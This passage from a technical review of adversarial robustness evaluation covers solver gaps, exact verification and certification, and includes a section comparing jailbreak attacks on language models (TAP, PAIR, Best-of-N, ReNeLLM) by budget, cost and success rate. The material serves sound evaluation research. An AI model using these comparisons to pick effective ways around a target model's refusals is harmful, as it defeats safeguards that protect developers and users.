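Gosch and colleagues' results show how much the solver can matter. On the citation graph CiteSeer, when attacks could change 25% of the edges, the standard graph neural network GCN kept 38.0% accuracy under PR-BCD and 45.3% under LR-BCD. This order is expected, because LR-BCD also limits the changes at each node, which leaves the attacker fewer options. For another network, GAT, the order was reversed, with 35.7% accuracy under PR-BCD and 29.4% under LR-BCD.

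The GAT figures are averages over three random data splits, and they vary widely. But if both attacks ran on the same trained networks, PR-BCD overestimated GAT's average accuracy by at least 6.3 points.

Gosch and colleagues also identified an evaluation error that a stronger solver can't fix. Earlier studies often let the model use the unaltered test nodes during training, so it could achieve perfect robustness by memorizing the original graph and ignoring the altered one. Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training to prevent this.

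### What to equalise for language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can relax tokens into continuous values, but then has to round them back to real tokens, which may undo the attack's effect.

Many attacks on language models don't use gradients. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use fixed templates, some use repeated random sampling, and others use a second language model to write the prompts. No common solver covers all of these, so researchers try to equalise the attacks' resources instead. AttackBench's cap on forward and backward passes doesn't carry over easily, because evaluators can't count passes inside a closed model or compare a pass through a small model with one through a large model.

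Three groups chose different approaches in 2026:

- He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give every attack the same number of calls to the target model and count calls to the attacker's own model separately.
- Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, add up the arithmetic operations of all the models involved.
- Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, run each attack with the settings from its own paper and record the cost of each run.

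| | Fair ASR | Risk Under Pressure | Jailbreak Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 11 | 3 | 30 |
| Target models in the main comparison | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit | 100 calls to the target | 10 steps | Each paper's own |
| Judge of success | LlamaGuard4 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o |

The argument for counting target calls is that every attack on a closed model must make them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count arithmetic operations because attacks differ so much in computation per step. By their formula, one step of a gradient attack takes dozens of times as much computation as one ordinary reply. For someone attacking an open model on their own hardware, computation matters more than the number of calls.

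### How the budget and the unit change the ranking

He and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed when the budget increased. With five calls per request, TAP, which uses a second language model, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and Best-of-N, a sampling attack, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. The ranking also depends on the target model. On GPT-4o, TAP was 30.5 percentage points ahead at 100 calls.

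Changing the unit can also reverse a ranking. The ReNeLLM attack averaged 3.9 target calls per request across the five models, the fewest of any attack for which the study reports an average, but it calls the attacker's own model many times before it contacts the target. At the same success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PAIR, another attack that uses a second model, generally needed more target calls than ReNeLLM but far fewer calls to the attacker's model.

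Ehghaghi and colleagues' figures seem to show a similar reversal between PAIR and a template attack. The table lists the three models on which PAIR had the higher success rate after ten steps. The last two columns give how much computation, in trillions of operations, each attack had used when it first succeeded on half of the requests.

| Model | PAIR, success | Template, success | PAIR, computation | Template, computation |
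|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-DPO | 75% | 67% | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |

The point of measurement changes here along with the unit. The success rates are measured at the end of the run, while the computation figures are measured earlier, when each attack had reached 50%. The template attack might also have reached 50% in fewer steps. To isolate the effect of the unit, one would have to compare steps and computation at the same success rate.

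The absolute figures are also doubtful. The published formula includes the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens per reply. By that formula, one judgement takes about 32 trillion operations, yet some reported totals are below ten trillion. Counting the judge in full would make PAIR and the template attack more similar in computation per step, so a ranking by computation would look more like a ranking by steps.

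### Each attack at its own settings

Jailbreak Foundry uses language models to turn papers into working code and runs all 30 attacks with one dataset and one judge. This removes many differences between papers, but attacks that make one attempt are still compared with attacks that make many. The results show how well each attack works when used as its inventors recommend, not which method makes better use of the same resources.

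Fang and colleagues first checked the code by repeating one experiment from each paper. On average, their success rates were 0.26 points above the published ones. The averages are this close partly because they revised the code when a result was more than ten points too low but not when it was too high. Individual results differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points in either direction, so when two attacks come from separate papers, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one is stronger.

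### Errors by the judge

Another model usually judges whether a jailbreak has produced a harmful reply. Because that model can be wrong, the measured success rate is not a reliable lower bound on the true rate. It is reliable for image classifiers, because anyone can check whether the label is wrong, so every valid success proves an error.

More attempts make this problem worse, because an attack counts as successful if the judge accepts any reply. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 calls, compared with about 5% over five calls. Even under the same call limit, an attack that uses more calls is more exposed to this error, so an evaluator should have people or a second judge check a sample of the successes at each budget.

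## How can one tell whether the model or the solver produced the result?

Several of the largest optimisation gaps described above were found only when another group wrote a stronger attack. An evaluator can catch many such gaps earlier with tests that take less work than inventing a new attack. It makes sense to check the outputs and the projection routine first, because a fault in either can invalidate every later test.

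### Recomputing the distances

The evaluator first measures the distance between each altered input and its original, using code separate from the attack's, and checks that every pixel value is valid. Reusing the attack's distance function would hide any error in it. For Wasserstein budgets, a general linear-programming solver can compute exact distances for a sample of small images, though it would be far too slow to run inside the attack.

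The organisers of a yearly contest for software that proves or refutes properties of neural networks follow the same principle. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), when tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers then run the network on that input themselves and ignore the tool's reported output.

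Any published result should include two figures from this test. The first is the share of altered inputs that lie outside the allowed set, along with the largest amount by which any of them exceeds the limit. Inputs outside the set count as successes only if they still work after repair. The second is the share of the budget that the attack used on inputs where it failed. A low share suggests a weak projection, as with the Sinkhorn attack that used an average of 0.11 of a budget of 0.5, but it doesn't prove one, because the highest loss can lie in the interior of the set. A fully used budget doesn't prove much either, since the attack may have moved the input in a poor direction.

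### Testing the projection routine

The projection routine should then run alone on convex problems with known answers. The simplest is to project a point already inside the set. The routine should return that point unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn did not.

For a convex set, an evaluator can also check an answer without knowing the right one. An allowed point z is the nearest to the proposed point u exactly when

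(u − z) · (w − z) ≤ 0 for every allowed point w

In the earlier example, the l1 budget is 0.4, the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, and PGD proposes the change (0.6, 0.5). Clipping before the l1 projection gives (0, 0.4). With w = (0.1, 0.3), the product is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is positive, so (0, 0.4) isn't the nearest point. Trying random points w may miss a violation, but the worst w solves the linear problem in Frank-Wolfe, so the check is exact wherever that problem has a simple solution.

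Running the whole attack on a linear model tests the projection and the steps together, because the worst margin is known. Passing these tests rules out many programming errors, but it doesn't show how well the attack works on a neural network, whose loss has many peaks.

### Steps and restarts

The next step is to plot the best loss so far against the number of steps, and robust accuracy against the number of restarts, extending both curves until they flatten. Default settings may stop well before that. Liang and colleagues raised AutoAttack's limit of 100 steps to 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, and recorded when Auto-PGD and FAB found their best points on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet-100 images. The best point often came after step 100, and the exact step varied widely between images. They warn that even the higher limits may have been too low.

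This is weaker evidence about Auto-PGD than it looks, because Auto-PGD's step sizes depend on the step limit. In a 500-step run the first checkpoint comes at step 110, so at step 100 the attack is still taking its largest steps, whereas a 100-step run has finished refining its answer by then. An evaluator should compare separate runs of 100, 200 and 400 steps instead of reading all three values from one long run. FAB has no such schedule, so the finding applies to it more directly. For both attacks, finding a better point late in the run changes robust accuracy only if it turns a failed attack into a successful one.

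Flat curves can also be misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test inputs have errors that each random start has a 1% chance of finding. Going from 10 to 20 starts would break about nine more inputs and lower accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, so the curve would look flat. But about 82 of the 100 would still count as robust after 20 starts. Finding the error in any one of these inputs with 95% probability takes 299 starts.

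### Raising the budget

The evaluator then raises the budget until the attacker can replace the whole input. If measured accuracy rises along the way or levels off above zero, as it did for the ballot classifier, the solver is missing errors. The attack needs enough steps to cross the larger set of allowed inputs, because too few steps will make it fail.

A solver that drives accuracy to zero at a huge budget may still miss errors at the budget of interest. Checking that accuracy falls to zero also doesn't suit every threat model. Rotating an image of a pig can't make it an image of an airliner, and an attack on tabular data can't change fixed features, so accuracy may stay above zero however far the limits are raised.

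### Starting one solver from another's solutions

When two solvers disagree, the evaluator can start each from the other's final points, with the same loss and allowed set. If solver B starts from solver A's final points on the inputs A failed to break, and raises the loss within a few small steps, then A had not reached a local maximum. In an earlier example, a faulty projection shrank every change by 10% and kept the changes below 0.09. PGD with an exact projection, started from that attack's final points, would move past 0.09 on its first step.

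If B can't improve A's points but finds higher losses from its own starting points, A probably converged to lower local maxima, and more restarts may help it. If neither solver improves the other's points, both may have reached local maxima, but there could be a higher one that neither found. The evaluator should keep the starting point as a candidate, so that B can't make A's result worse, and should count both solvers' passes.

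### Planting an adversarial example

The solver can also be tested on a model that certainly has an error to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model for each test image:

1. They draw random points well inside the allowed set and others on its edge.
2. They keep the defended network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another.
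3. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the original image. Otherwise they skip the image.
4. They run the original attack on the new model, along with a random search that tries about as many points.

If the random search also succeeds, the test is too easy to be informative. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For defences that detect and reject altered inputs, they add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the normal test, but it should then fail the inverted one.

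If an evaluation fails the test, its results are unreliable, but this does not prove that the defence is weak. Passing the test is only modest evidence that the evaluation is reliable, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses a similar name for its planted inputs, but its method finds inputs on which the model is especially weak and doesn't measure how many errors PGD misses. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of a network's CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images near the decision boundary. After adversarial training, a 20-step PGD attack restored the original label on 91.10% of the planted images that the network had learned, while the success rate on ordinary images was 36.82%.

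### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several of these checks into automatic warnings. Each of its six indicators points to a particular failure and a remedy.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Part of the model has no usable gradient | Replace that part with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients |
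| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Noisy gradients | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | The code returns the wrong point | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in loss came in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early | Use more or larger steps |
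| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every part in the loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | The search gets stuck in a flat region or at a poor peak | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two checks before the attack, on about ten inputs, because bad gradients would make a full run pointless. The next three checks use the record of the finished attack. If the attack still fails and the checks haven't explained why, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on a small sample. The PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks was prone to silent success.

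Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, with 100 test images for each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original type of attack, two versions of Auto-PGD, and the repaired attack.

| Defence | Warnings for the original attack | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
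| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on added noise and nearby changes | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
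| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every attack that left accuracy more than ten points above the best result triggered at least one warning. Plain PGD triggered none on an undefended network, where it reduced accuracy to 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, where it reduced accuracy to 48%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose most of the defences because others had already found those defences' evaluations faulty. Two sound evaluations are also too few to estimate how often the indicators give false alarms.

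False alarms may be a problem for the last indicator. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six further models with published claims of robustness, and the unconstrained attack failed on two to ten of the ten sampled images per model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because an attack can fail when unconstrained and still work well at 8/255. Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget, so a very large budget may push most pixels straight to black or full brightness, where the gradients could be poor. The warning is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't establish a gap at the original budget. Pintor and colleagues also stress that the absence of a warning doesn't rule out a gap.

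### Exact verification

None of these tests can prove that a solver found every error. For small networks, an exact verifier can. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the whole network as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The difficult part is the ReLU, a common network unit that outputs its input t if t is positive and zero otherwise. If t must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, these constraints describe the output r exactly:

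r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ u · a, r ≤ t − l · (1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

Setting a to 0 forces r to be 0, and setting a to 1 forces r to equal t. A solver then searches for an allowed input at which a wrong class has the highest score. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists.

Each 0-or-1 variable doubles the number of combinations, but most units never switch within a small allowed set, so they don't need one. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image could switch at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average.

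The MNIST results give PGD's exact optimisation gap. Each convolutional network in the table was trained separately for the budget shown.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 points |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
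| Convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

PGD's gap can be tiny on one network and almost ten points on another with the same design. Tjeng and colleagues also examined which errors PGD missed from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but it succeeded much less often as that distance approached the budget. They suggest that images near that limit have fewer starting points from which PGD can reach an error. A network could therefore look robust to PGD because many of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget.

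Verification doesn't always finish. On another MNIST network, with a limit of 20 minutes per image, the verifier left about 16% of the images undecided, so the network's true accuracy under attack lay somewhere between 69.19% and 85.64%. Its accuracy under PGD was 88.49%, which means PGD overestimated the true accuracy by at least 2.85 and at most 19.30 percentage points.

An evaluator can calibrate a new solver on small verified networks, where verification reveals any errors the solver misses. The gap between the error rate the solver finds and the verified rate may be different on a larger model.

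### Certified lower bounds

Where exact verification takes too long, faster methods can still give a lower bound on robust accuracy, called the certified accuracy, and this puts an upper bound on the optimisation gap. For the convolutional network at a budget of 0.4, the best earlier certificate covered 37.51% of the images. Accuracy under PGD was 60.78%, so the certificate would have bounded the gap at 23.27 points, more than twice its true size. In one test by Tjeng and colleagues on ordinary networks, the best certified distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

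Some networks make certification easy by design. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output scores can change as the input changes. Under l2, no change smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

can alter the label. If L is 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the label is safe up to a distance of about 0.35. One forward pass is enough to compute this. Randomised smoothing, another common method, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. Its certificate holds only with high probability, and it covers the voting classifier instead of the original network.

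Certificates can be wrong too, so attacks are a useful check on them. If an attack finds an error inside a certified distance, the certifier has a fault. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) runs this check with AutoAttack and finds no such errors. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn that a common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified distance too large.

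### How far verification has come

Seven tools competed in VNN-COMP 2025, and α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with a systematic search, came first. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. The image benchmarks include networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only one pixel, so the parameter count is a poor measure of the benchmark's difficulty.

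The remaining cases are hard to settle even for small vision transformers. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the perturbation budget is 1/255. The benchmark's designers discarded images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and those that a simple method could easily prove robust, which left only images that neither method could settle. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

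Research on certified training still relies on small models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, which give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, but its networks have seven layers. Its perturbation budget for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, is 1/255. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) names Lipschitz-based methods as the state of the art.

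These certification methods don't work for the models that resist attacks best. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Brau and colleagues point out that a similar record, 74% after training on 300 million generated images, has no certificate. For such a model, the only proven lower bound on robust accuracy is zero, so certification can't limit how far the accuracy under attack might exceed the true robust accuracy.

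For other threat models, exact verification with linear constraints works only if the allowed set is a union of shapes with flat faces. The Wasserstein set qualifies, but a plain transport plan for one MNIST image adds more than 600,000 variables to the problem. Levine and Feizi's Wasserstein certificates cover their own smoothed classifiers, not the networks that Wu and colleagues attacked. For rotations and shifts, an evaluator could divide the ranges of the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts into small cells and bound the pixel values in each cell.

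A set defined by LPIPS has curved boundaries and depends on a second network, and there seems to be no useful bound for ordinary classifiers under that distance. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count edits to the input, which suit classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A certificate against jailbreaks would also need an exact definition of a harmful reply, which a judge model that makes mistakes doesn't provide.
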